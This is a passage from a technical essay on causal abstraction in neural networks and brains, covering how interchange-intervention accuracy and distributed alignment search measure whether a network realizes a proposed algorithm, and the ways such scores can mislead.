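It depends on two properties of the distance. One is the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance from H's prediction to L's translated result is never greater than the total distance by way of N's translated result. The KL divergence lacks this property, which is why the problem arises in the air conditioner example.

The other property is that translation never increases the distance. The Jensen–Shannon distance depends on how well an ideal observer can tell two sources of results apart, and translating the results into coarser terms can't help an observer who could have done the translation alone. L and N are therefore at least as hard to tell apart in H's terms as in N's. Random variation in how people carry out a high-level intervention isn't a problem either, because the error already covers the worst case. A metric that the researcher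 picks for each level satisfies the triangle inequality, but translation may increase the distances it gives. Rischel and Weichwald note that errors defined in the style of Beckers and colleagues add up in the same way if the maps between levels never increase distances, which means that k is at most 1.

In a deterministic system, any difference has the maximum Jensen–Shannon distance of 1, so the threshold in the threshold example can't magnify the gap between 0.49 and 0.51 any further. The guarantee still holds, but it is useless for such a system because the first imperfect step already brings the sum to 1.

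Noise makes the guarantee more useful. Suppose the two units' activities vary randomly, one around 0.49 and the other around 0.51, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two distributions overlap almost entirely, and the distance between them is about 0.085. The units exceed the threshold 46% and 54% of the time, respectively, and the distance between the distributions of those outcomes is about 0.068. So in a noisy system such as a brain, a small error at the lower level can be evidence of a small error at the higher level.

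Rischel and Weichwald suggest a practical use for this. If experiments show that a neural model is within some error of the real brain, we can calculate the error between the neural model and a cognitive model and add the two. The sum is an upper limit on how far the cognitive model can be from the brain, and finding it takes no new experiments on the brain. The limit weakens as the chain of models grows. With ten steps of 0.1 each, the limit is 1, which every pair of models satisfies.

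The combined error can also be smaller than the first step's error. Zennaro and colleagues point out that a further abstraction need not raise the error, and for the usual kind of error, a one-state model at the top always reduces it to zero. A cognitive model may therefore fit a brain better than the neural model between them does. Closeness at the top also doesn't guarantee closeness further down, because translating to a higher level can hide large differences.

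These results all concern worst-case errors over interventions. Méloux and colleagues prove a similar result for averages, using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the step from L to N is exact, the combined error equals the error of the step from N to H. Otherwise, the combined error is at most the sum of the two steps' errors. The proof assumes that the interventions on L, once translated to N, have the same probabilities as the interventions used to test N against H.

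This condition is easy to break, because an average error depends on how often each intervention occurs. Suppose a neural model fails on one pattern of activity, which makes up 1% of its tests against the cognitive model. A chip copies the neural model perfectly, but this pattern makes up half of the chip's tests. The average error is 0 between the chip and the neural model and 0.01 between the neural model and the cognitive model, but 0.5 between the chip and the cognitive model.

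Zennaro and colleagues show that, with their measures, errors can be added up along a chain but not across the parts of one system, whether the parts act one after another or side by side. Small errors for each brain region, tested separately, therefore do not give a limit on the error when several regions are involved together.

### Splitting an approximate fit into two steps

Some approximate abstractions can be split into an approximation and an exact abstraction. Beckers and colleagues give the ideal gas law as an example. The approximation is to assume that gas particles collide without friction. The exact abstraction then replaces the particles' kinetic energy with temperature.

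To attempt a split, we can either alter the low-level system slightly to get an L′ that realizes H exactly, or leave the system unchanged and alter the computation to get an H′ that the system realizes exactly.

A suitable L′ always exists when the alignment is constructive, meaning that each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. Beckers and colleagues prove this by building one. For each value of a high-level variable, they pick one pattern of the variable's group to represent it. After an intervention, they run H and give each group the pattern for the value that H assigns, except that a group set by the intervention keeps its setting. The construction uses L's variables and their possible values, but not its rules.

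The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because L′ is really H written out in L's variables, and the proof puts no limit on how far L′ is from L. The theorem also holds however large the original error is. With enough parts to align, even Searle's wall has an altered version that runs WordStar, because the alteration can replace every rule by which the parts affect one another. To show that a brain nearly realizes some cognitive model, we would have to find an L′ and also show that it is close to the brain.

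If the alignment isn't constructive, there may be no L′ at all. Suppose L has three bits, A, B and C, which all copy an outside factor fixed at 0. H has two variables that are always 0. The alignment sets the first to 1 when A and B differ, and the second to 1 when B and C differ. We may set A or B. For L′ to match H exactly, its three bits must always agree, so setting B must change A and setting A must change B, but these models do not allow causal loops.

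The second way of splitting can fail even with a constructive alignment. In another of their examples, L is a chain of three bits in which X₁ copies an outside factor U, X₂ copies X₁, and X₃ copies X₂. The alignment groups the two ends of the chain, so Y₁ is the pair (X₁, X₃) and Y₂ is X₂. In H, both parts of Y₁ copy U, and Y₂ copies the first part of Y₁. We may set X₂, and we may set X₁ and X₃ together but not separately. With U at 0, L behaves as follows.

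| Intervention on the chain | X₁, X₂, X₃ | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set X₁ to 1 and X₃ to 0 | 1, 1, 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Set X₁ to 0 and X₃ to 1 | 0, 0, 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Set X₂ to 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Set X₂ to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

H is wrong only in the last row, where it predicts (0, 0) for Y₁. If we count wrong bits, its largest error is one bit out of three. But no change to H's rules can remove that error. The first two rows show that setting Y₁ changes Y₂, and the last two show that setting Y₂ changes Y₁, so an exact H′ would need each variable to depend on the other, which is again a loop. We can instead alter the chain so that X₃ copies X₁ rather than X₂. The system then realizes H exactly, but the altered chain leaves out X₂'s effect on X₃.

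The same difficulty could easily arise in brains. One region may send a signal to a second region and later receive a signal back. A cognitive model that treats the first region as a single variable merges the start and end of this chain, which creates a loop. Using separate variables for the region's early and late activity would remove the loop, but those would not be the variables in the psychologist's original model.

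## What does interchange-intervention accuracy measure?

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the usual score for neural networks, is the share of matched interventions after which the network L and the high-level model H give the same output. In every intervention, the researcher copies part of the network's internal state from its run on one input into its run on another.

### Copying a state from one input to another

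An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs a model M on the source and notes the value of some internal variable V, then runs M on the base while holding V at that value. We can write the result as

Swap(M, b, s, V) = the output of M on base b, with V set to the value it takes on source s.

In H, V is a single variable X. In the network, it is the group of units G(X) that the alignment assigns to X. The score is then

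IIA = the share of pairs (b, s) for which τ(Swap(L, b, s, G(X))) = Swap(H, b, s, X),

where τ reads the network's output in H's terms, for example by counting any positive number as "true". Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define the score over all ordered pairs of inputs. A task with N inputs has N² pairs for each variable, so for large tasks researchers test a random sample.

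The change to B₁ in the hand-built network was an interchange intervention. This kind of test uses only patterns that some input produces, and the researcher doesn't need to work out beforehand which value each pattern stands for. As Geiger and colleagues explain in *Causal Abstraction*, a pattern stands for whatever value H gives X on the input that produced it. If two inputs produced the same pattern but H gave X different values on them, this rule would assign that pattern two values, and H could not be an exact abstraction under that alignment.

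1 − IIA is the average error in the network's output after a swap, so it doesn't measure how the network reaches that output. An IIA of 100% over all pairs therefore shows that the network exactly realizes a reduced version of H containing only the inputs, X and the output. To test a longer chain of steps, the researcher has to swap each step's variable too.

If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the test is only whether the network gives H's answer. When H solves the task, IIA over such pairs equals task accuracy. So IIA extends the usual test of behavior to cases where someone has altered the network's internal state.

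### A network that is always right and scores 81.25%

Geiger, Wu and colleagues show how far the two can come apart with a network that computes "and". In H, the variable V₁ copies the first input, V₂ copies the second, and the output is true if both are true. The network L has two hidden units and takes 1 for true and 0 for false:

- h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
- h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂
- y = h₁ + h₂ − 1, and the answer is "true" if y is above 0.

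| Input | h₁ | h₂ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.5 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.45 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

The network is right on all four inputs. The alignment pairs V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. Suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and we replace the base value of V₁ with its source value. In H, V₁ becomes true and V₂ is already true, so the output is true. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.45 and h₂ stays at 0.5, so y is −0.05 and the output is false.

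Swapping each of the two variables across 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 interventions. For each variable, H predicts "true" in four of the 16 cases, and the network's output matches in only one of them, where base and source are both (true, true). It matches in all 12 cases where H predicts "false". The network therefore fails six interventions, for an IIA of 26/32, or 81.25%. In four of the failures, y is exactly 0. Counting zero as true would raise the IIA to 93.75% without changing the network's behavior on ordinary inputs.

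The failures come from the small weights of 0.05. In H, V₁ depends only on the first input, but each hidden unit of the network is also slightly affected by the other input. When both inputs are true, the two large weights add up to only 0.95, and the total exceeds 1 only because of the small weights. A swap can remove their contribution. Ordinary testing cannot reveal this, because no input puts the hidden units in the state (0.45, 0.5).

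Perfect behavior is therefore compatible with more than one internal structure. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also show this by training the network on the outcomes of swaps, a method they call interchange intervention training. After one update to the weights, y in the failed example rises to about 0.13 and all 32 interventions match, while the answers to the four ordinary inputs stay the same.

But the 81.25% describes the network under one alignment. Since h₁ and h₂ together determine x₁ and x₂, we can redescribe the hidden layer in terms of x₁ and x₂. Swapping these new variables gives the right output every time. If we may translate a system before looking for a constructive abstraction, then even the original network computes "and" in the way H does. A low score may mean only that the researcher has divided up the network in the wrong way.

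### Finding variables that are spread over many units

Distributed alignment search (DAS) automatically looks for a better division. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* for variables that no separate group of units carries. DAS learns a rotation of a hidden layer's coordinates, the kind of translation that revealed the three-gate circuit in a trained network.

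1. Choose a layer, and decide how many of the rotated coordinates each variable of H will get.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate the layer's activity in both runs.
3. Overwrite the variable's coordinates in the base run with those from the source run, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with H's prediction for the same swap, adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeat with other pairs.

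The network's own weights stay fixed throughout, so only the alignment changes.

The 2023 paper illustrates this with another network for "and", whose hidden layer is its input rotated by 20 degrees. The hidden units are h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and the network outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. Suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, true), and we swap V₁. H predicts "true". If we copy the unit h₁, the hidden layer becomes (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". If we instead undo the rotation before copying, the coordinates are x₁ and x₂. Copying the first coordinate gives (1, 1), and rotating again by 20 degrees gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the network outputs "true". Across the 32 possible interventions, the network matches H in 30 when we swap single units and in all 32 when we swap rotated coordinates.

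A rotation preserves right angles, which limits what DAS can find. In the network that scores 81.25%, the two inputs push the hidden layer in directions about 78 degrees apart, and no rotation brings the score to 100%. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that the structure is absent. A successful search also needs a check, such as testing the rotation on pairs not used in the search, because DAS chooses the rotation to maximize the score that the researcher reports.

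### Results from 2021 to 2023

The first large study, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), came before both DAS and IIA. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT, an early language model from Google, got 88.5% of a hard test set right, while an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. The high-level model was a tree that works out how matching words in the two sentences relate, then matching phrases, then the whole sentences. The researchers tested each intermediate step separately.

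They took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly, ran swaps on all one million ordered pairs, and searched for the largest set of examples within which every swap matched. These sets were sizeable in BERT for almost every step of the tree, and much smaller in the LSTM. The size of the largest set measures how many inputs the fit is exact on, whereas IIA averages over all pairs. They also trained probes, which are classifiers that predict a variable from the network's internal state. For the relation between the sentences' objects, probes succeeded at nearly every location in BERT, but swaps worked at only a few. A network can evidently hold information in many places where it doesn't affect the output.

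"Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations" (2023) introduced DAS and applied it to hierarchical equality, a task that involves comparing two pairs of objects. The paper describes training a three-layer network until it made no mistakes, then trying three candidates for H. The table gives the highest IIA that DAS reached in each layer.

| What H's internal variables record | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
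|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

For the first candidate, a search through groups of whole units reached only 0.60 in layer 1, and the whole-unit alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. The researchers also tried to split the coordinates for "the first pair matches" further, to see whether they encoded the identity of the first object. The result was about 0.50, so those coordinates seem to record whether the objects match but not which objects they are. These scores are for the pairs that DAS trained on, and each is the best of three runs, so they are somewhat inflated.

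The same paper tested BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The proposed H has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. DAS reached an IIA of 100% in BERT's ninth layer. But a second rotation split the entailment coordinates into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 98%. BERT had apparently stored the two words separately, and the 100% IIA had not distinguished this from storing whether the first entails the second.

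In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied a much larger network, Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model that follows written instructions. They also extended DAS to learn how many coordinates each variable needs. Alpaca had to say "yes" if a price lay between two limits and "no" otherwise, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. All four candidates for H solve the task perfectly, but they use different internal variables.

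| What H's internal variables record | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first candidate is a less detailed version of the second, so the two are compatible. The alignments also carried over to new conditions. One that DAS learned with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.95 with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. The alignment for the second candidate scored 0.83 both when irrelevant text came before the instruction and when the answers were "True" and "False". These results are better evidence than the original scores, since a rotation that merely suited the training examples would probably have failed at least one of these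 tests.

### Scores on more recent models

These studies are hard to compare because each used its own task and test pairs. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) set up a common benchmark with fixed pairs. One of its tasks is two-digit addition, where the variable is the digit carried from the ones column to the tens. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, the carry changes from 1 to 0, and H predicts that the network will answer 32 instead of 42. In a multiple-choice task, H first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. The source can differ from the base in both its letters and the position of the right answer, so swapping the position should produce a different output from swapping the letter. The benchmark leaves out examples that the network gets wrong without intervention.

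*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used this benchmark. The table gives the IIA, in percent, at the best layer of Llama-3.1, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters. "Whole state" means the researchers copied everything in the layer at one position in the text, without trying to isolate the variable.

| Variable | Whole state | DAS | Best competition entry |
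|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the right answer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Position of the right answer | 68 | 91 | 94 |
| Continent of a city | 62 | 83 | 89 |
| Country of a city | 53 | 64 | 79 |
| Language of a city | 57 | 70 | 79 |
| Carried 1 in addition | 45 | 65 | 65 |

The 100% for the answer's letter is not very impressive, because copying the whole state also scores 100%. The result for the answer's position is stronger, because DAS scores 23 points higher than copying the whole state. For the carried 1, the best score is only 65%, although Llama-3.1 gets 96% of the additions right. On Google's smaller Gemma-2, no method scores above 44%. Llama-3.1 may add without a separate carry, or it may store the carry in a form that none of these methods can isolate.

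*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026) reports even less success in finding the carry, using four-digit problems and two versions of a model from different stages of training. On new problems, the learned swaps worked 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. These figures are not directly comparable with the 65%, partly because the models differ and partly because of how the swaps are scored. Every swap in the 2026 test should change one digit of the answer, and it counts as a success only if the model gives exactly the new answer. A swap that has no effect therefore scores zero, whereas IIA in general can count such a swap as a success.

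### How much of the score comes free?

Researchers often draw strong conclusions from high IIA. For example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses DAS to study how language models handle pronouns, takes a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the proposed model. How high the score must be to support that conclusion depends on what a useless alignment would score.

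Suppose that in the hierarchical equality task half of all pairs match, and we swap the variable for the first pair. If the first pair matches in both base and source, or in neither, H's output stays the same. This happens half the time. An "intervention" that changes nothing in the network therefore agrees with H in half of all cases, provided that the network solves the task. Let b be this baseline. If an alignment works properly on a share q of the interventions, and on the rest agrees with H only as often as doing nothing would, then

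IIA = q + (1 − q) × b, so q = (IIA − b) / (1 − b).

When b is 0.5, an IIA of 0.90 becomes 0.80, and an IIA of 0.50 becomes zero. The scores of 0.73 and 0.60 for whole units in the trained network become 0.46 and 0.20. Statisticians use the same formula to correct for chance agreement between two raters.

The baseline depends on the inputs and can be much higher than a half. If every object is drawn at random from ten shapes, a pair matches only one time in ten. The base and the source then disagree about the first pair in 18% of cases, so doing nothing scores 82%, and an IIA of 90% is rescaled to 44%. For the network that computes "and", doing nothing gives the right output for 24 of the 32 interventions, so the baseline is 75% and the IIA of 81.25% is rescaled to 25%.

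For Alpaca, we can use the random rotations as the baseline. Correcting for it changes the four scores from 0.90, 0.86, 0.70 and 0.72 to roughly 0.80, 0.72, 0.25 and 0.30. The ranking stays the same, but the midpoint model drops from about three-quarters of the best candidate's score to less than a third.

Rescaling doesn't show which kind of swap fails. With a baseline of one half, an IIA of 90% rescales to 80%. The network could be failing on a fifth of the swaps that should change its answer and none of those that shouldn't, on a fifth of those that shouldn't and none of those that should, or on a tenth of each. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of swap distinguishes these cases. The "and" network succeeds on only four of the eight swaps that should change its answer, but on 22 of the 24 that should leave it unchanged.

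Some published work does something close to this. The 2021 study of BERT required each set of matching examples to include at least one swap that should change the output, and it calculated success rates from only those swaps. *HyperDAS* (2025) describes two scores in RAVEL, the benchmark that the tasks about cities come from. The first is the share of swaps that change an attribute when they should, and the second is the share that leave an untargeted attribute unchanged. An intervention that does nothing gets a perfect score on the second but zero on the first.

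Explicit rescaling is rarer. Wu and colleagues color their charts of Alpaca's layers on a scale from the random-rotation baseline to the model's task accuracy, but they print raw scores. Their upper limit is reasonable because H always answers correctly and Alpaca doesn't, so even the right alignment might score only about 0.85. The best candidate still exceeds this limit, since a swap sometimes corrects an error. Mueller and colleagues rescale in the part of their benchmark that asks which components of a network matter for a task, where 0 means no better than a network with every component disabled and 1 means as good as the full network. For variables such as the carried 1, they report raw IIA alongside the whole-state scores for comparison, as do Arad and colleagues.

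## When does a high score fail to show that a computation is realized?

A score far above its baseline can still fail to show that the network realizes the computation. The alignment may perform part of the computation that we then credit to the network, or a swap may send the network through pathways that it never uses on its own. The test may also omit the variables that H gets wrong, or include too few interventions to cover the cases where H fails.

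### When the alignment does the computing

Suppose a network for "and" has a hidden layer with two units. One holds a serial number for the input, and the other holds the finished answer. Only the answer affects the output. In H, V₁ copies the first input, V₂ copies the second, and the output combines them. The network has already combined the inputs by this layer, so the layer comes too late to match V₁ and V₂. But we can still translate its states, one to one, into pairs of values for V₁ and V₂.

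| Input | Hidden layer (serial number, answer) | Translation (V₁, V₂) |
|---|---|---|
| true, true | (1, 1) | (true, true) |
| true, false | (2, 0) | (true, false) |
| false, true | (3, 0) | (false, true) |
| false, false | (4, 0) | (false, false) |

With (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, swapping V₁ gives (true, true). The table turns this back into (1, 1), so the network outputs "true", as H predicts. All the other swaps also match H's predictions, so the IIA is 100%. But the table combined the two values, and the network only read off the answer.

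Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such translations are available very widely. Over interchange interventions, any algorithm for a task is an exact abstraction of any network under some one-to-one translation, provided that

- the possible inputs are countable, as sentences are;
- different inputs produce different states in every layer;
- for every possible output, each layer has some state that leads to it;
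- the network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The translation can work much like the table. Every input has its own state, so the translation can assign that state the values H's variables have on that input. A swap may produce a combination of values that no input produces, but the translation can map that combination to any state that leads to the output H predicts.

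These assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that, if we ignore rounding, an untrained transformer (the design behind most language models) almost certainly gives different inputs different states. But the theorem doesn't show that anyone could find the translation from a limited number of examples, so they also ran experiments.

They returned to hierarchical equality, the task of comparing two pairs of objects, and tried three kinds of alignment: groups of whole units, rotations, and non-linear maps. Each non-linear map was a small neural network that could also run backwards. With rotations, the IIA fell sharply by the third layer, as in the original study. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the kind of map. In an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map still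 reached an IIA of over 80%. If chance is about 50%, that is over 60% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

One candidate for H has an internal variable that copies the first object, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small for this variable. The theorem covers every algorithm, but a particular search will find only some of them.

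The results for language models were more extreme. The experiment used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". H has one internal variable, which records whether the two names reappear in the same order or in reverse. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, the untrained models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. The untrained models couldn't do the task, so they don't even meet the theorem's last condition.

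The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map gave an almost perfect score at every stage, including before training. Simpler non-linear maps reached 100% only later, and rotations came close only at the end, roughly in step with the model's performance. The maps also worked on new sentences, unless those sentences used names absent from the search.

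### Restricting the alignments or accepting them

One response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which the theorem doesn't cover. Sutter and colleagues suggest this restriction where there is reason to think that a network stores the variable linearly. Geiger and colleagues, who proposed causal abstraction as an account of implementation, offer some support for the restriction. If a variable is in a form that the network's later steps can easily use, H is more likely to predict what the network will do with new inputs.

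Networks can store variables non-linearly. Small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence of symbols can store each symbol as a vector whose direction gives the symbol and whose length gives its position. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because most searches use linear maps. If we forbid non-linear maps, we may miss a computation that is there, but if we allow them without limit, we can find the computation almost anywhere. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they see no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers who train probes had the same argument about how complex a probe should be and never settled it.

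Neuroscientists face the same problem when they relate brain recordings to models, usually by linear regression. Some think this method is too permissive, while others think it is too restrictive. Geiger and colleagues expect that the right restriction may differ between biological and artificial systems.

They also consider welcoming the theorem, since its proof gives a method for constructing an alignment, and they count even a contrived alignment as a real means of control. They compare the theorem with results in control theory and elsewhere showing that any agent with a certain competence must contain a corresponding internal structure. They concede that the method may be too complex to carry out, and that Sutter and colleagues found the maps hard to learn even though they knew the maps existed.

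The control is real, but it reveals little about the network. In the serial-number example, the person who makes the swap needs a table that already contains the answers. And if every network that solves a task realizes every algorithm for it, then all of these networks would have a degree of realization of 100%, and saying that one realizes H would add nothing to saying that it solves the task. Accepting the maps therefore seems reasonable if the goal is to steer a network, but not if the goal is to know which computation it carries out.

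### States that the system never enters

Even with a linear map, an interchange intervention can combine values from real runs into a state that no real run produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose that a network's ordinary states fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its center. The paper proves that some swaps will produce states outside the ordinary range unless that range is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. It also reports measurements of three common kinds of intervention in trained networks, including DAS. In each, the altered states differed from ordinary states more than two samples of ordinary states differed from each other.

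An unusual state isn't a fault in itself. Such states exposed the extra weights in the "and" network that scored 81.25%, and H itself goes into combinations that no input produces, such as B₁ registering "different" when the first pair matches. An unusual state is also harmless to most claims if later steps don't depend on what is unusual about it. If the next layer depends only on h₁ + h₂, adding 1 to h₁ and subtracting 1 from h₂ has no effect. Directions of change that don't affect the next layer make up its null space.

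An unusual state may produce the predicted output by an unusual route. Grant and colleagues construct a network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, each with two kinds of input. Three hidden units feed into a classification score, and a positive score means A. A common type of intervention turns a B into an A by adding the average A state minus the average B state to the hidden units.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
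|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention always succeeds, so it would get a perfect score. But for the first kind of B, it succeeds by activating unit 3, which is inactive on every ordinary input. If we move the altered state to the nearest point between the ordinary A states, unit 3 turns off and the network no longer outputs A. The successful swap is therefore no evidence of how the network normally recognizes an A.

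Such a route can also have effects that the test doesn't detect. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value that favors it. With ordinary states, the network answers C only if the context value is above 1.25. After the intervention on the first kind of B, a context value of 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only low context values would see no difference.

Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS to keep altered states closer to ordinary ones. For each swap, they average the ordinary states in which H's variables have the intended values, then penalize the altered state's distance from that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the IIA. In a simulated task, alignments with less divergence tended to score better on classes outside their training set. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller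 divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general method to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

### Two unrelated directions

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, described a related illusion involving two directions in a layer. One varies with a feature of the input but has no effect on later layers. The other would change the output if it varied, but it is dormant, meaning that it stays the same on every input.

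Suppose the ignored direction is 1 when the feature is present and −1 when it is absent, and the dormant direction is always 0. We align H's variable with the diagonal between them, then take its value from an input with the feature and swap it into an input without the feature. This moves the state along the diagonal from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The swap activates the dormant direction and changes the output, so the network appears to use the feature. A swap along either direction alone would not have changed the output.

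According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses a network's null space. This seems right, since variables spread over many units will often overlap with directions that later layers ignore. But the reply doesn't remove the worry about the dormant direction, which plays no part in the network's ordinary behavior.

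*Parasite Features* describes a harder case, which doesn't require a dormant direction. A competent language model writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one, so some direction in the model controls the number of the verb. Adding a unit that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections leaves the model's behavior unchanged. A researcher then tests a false H, in which feminine subjects take plural verbs.

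With invented figures, let the gender unit be −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and the number direction −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Swapping from "the woman" into "the man" along the diagonal moves the state from (−2, −1) to (0, 1), so the model writes "are", as the false H predicts. The paper calls this a parasite feature. The alignment takes its signal from one direction and uses it to change the value along another, although the model itself never connects the two.

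A check for unnatural states wouldn't help much here, because after the swap the number direction has its normal value for plural subjects and only the inert gender unit has an unusual value. The model's ordinary behavior does show that this H is wrong, since the model writes "is" after "the woman" without intervention. But checking ordinary behavior can't rule out an H that gives the right outputs and is wrong only about how the system reaches them.

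*Parasite Features* also reports parasite features in trained language models, for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition. The maps in those experiments were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations, so restricting the alignment to linear maps doesn't guarantee that a successful alignment has found something the network uses, even though it avoids the theorem about arbitrary maps.

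### What the test leaves out

Even with a reasonable alignment, IIA checks only outputs, and only after swaps of variables the researcher has chosen. Méloux and colleagues tested how much this matters on a benchmark of ten simulated systems, including a gas, a predator-prey population, a gene network and an old microprocessor. Each system comes with a high-level model that experts accept as correct, and with altered versions in which the model and the system no longer fit. They tested how well more than thirty measures could tell a good explanation from a bad one. Measures based on ordinary outputs, statistical similarity or the information in internal states did not do so reliably. Measures based on causal abstraction did best, but their results varied.

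Six further experiments isolate ways H can be wrong while its ordinary predictions stay right. The table shows which failures IIA detected and the results for a broader causal measure, with and without a test of the variables that the alignment leaves out.

| What H gets wrong | IIA | Broader measure | With left-out variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a resource that affects the number of prey | missed | missed | caught |
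| It omits a backup path that two left-out variables can switch on | missed | missed | caught |
| It gives an intermediate variable the wrong value and then compensates | missed | caught | caught |
| It includes a middle step that has no effect on the output | caught | caught | caught |
| It has the wrong rule for a value that never normally occurs | caught | caught | caught |
| It omits the effect of a middle step on the output | missed | caught | caught |

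The compensating error shows how IIA can miss a wrong intermediate step. The system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while H computes m = 3x and then z = ⅔m + 3. If we copy m from a run with x = 4, m becomes 8 in the system and 12 in H, and z is 11 in both. Every swap matches in this way because each model uses its own value of m. If we instead set m to 6 in both, z is 9 in the system and 7 in H.

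The last two rows are a little surprising. On the usual definition, IIA should miss the wrong rule, because no input produces the relevant value, and catch the missing effect, because copying the middle step changes the system's output but not H's. The benchmark's version probably intervenes differently. IIA would catch two of the six either way, so we can be more confident in how many it catches than in which ones.

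Méloux and colleagues call the measure in the last column the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). One version works as follows.

1. Choose at random how many of H's variables to set, which ones, and to what values. The values come from each variable's whole range, including values that no input produces.
2. Choose at random a low-level intervention that counts as the same setting under the alignment.
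3. In some of the trials, also disturb the low-level variables that the alignment leaves out, by giving them random values. Leave H alone, since H implies that these variables make no difference.
4. Run both models, and compare the high-level variables of interest, which can include intermediate ones.
5. Average the differences over many trials.

This measure is the usual average error, but with a more demanding choice of interventions. A second version starts with low-level interventions and translates them into high-level ones. The two versions are zero in the same cases but can otherwise give different values.

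Disturbing the variables that an abstraction leaves out can make an exact abstraction appear to fail. In the hand-built network for comparing pairs, the units k₁ to k₄ belong to no group, yet they carry the signal from the comparisons to the output. If all four inputs are 1 and we force k₁ to 1, the network's answer changes from "alike" to "not alike". The benchmark avoids this problem by letting researchers declare such variables internal, so that the test disturbs only variables that H treats as irrelevant. But a researcher could also declare a hidden pathway internal and never test it.

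The evidence for this part of the measure comes from only two of the ten systems, the logic circuit and the gene network, because the others have no left-out variables to disturb. The two experiments in which disturbing these variables changed the result were designed to require it. Random disturbances can also push a system into unnatural states. In the experiment with the value that never normally occurs, they sometimes did this to the valid pair, which raised its error and made the bad explanation harder to distinguish from it. It may therefore be impossible to test every left-out variable thoroughly while keeping the system within its ordinary range.

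Two other limits matter for trained networks and brains. Every system in the benchmark has a known high-level model and a clean alignment, and we have neither for a brain. CAE evaluates whatever alignment the researcher supplies, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived one could still pass.

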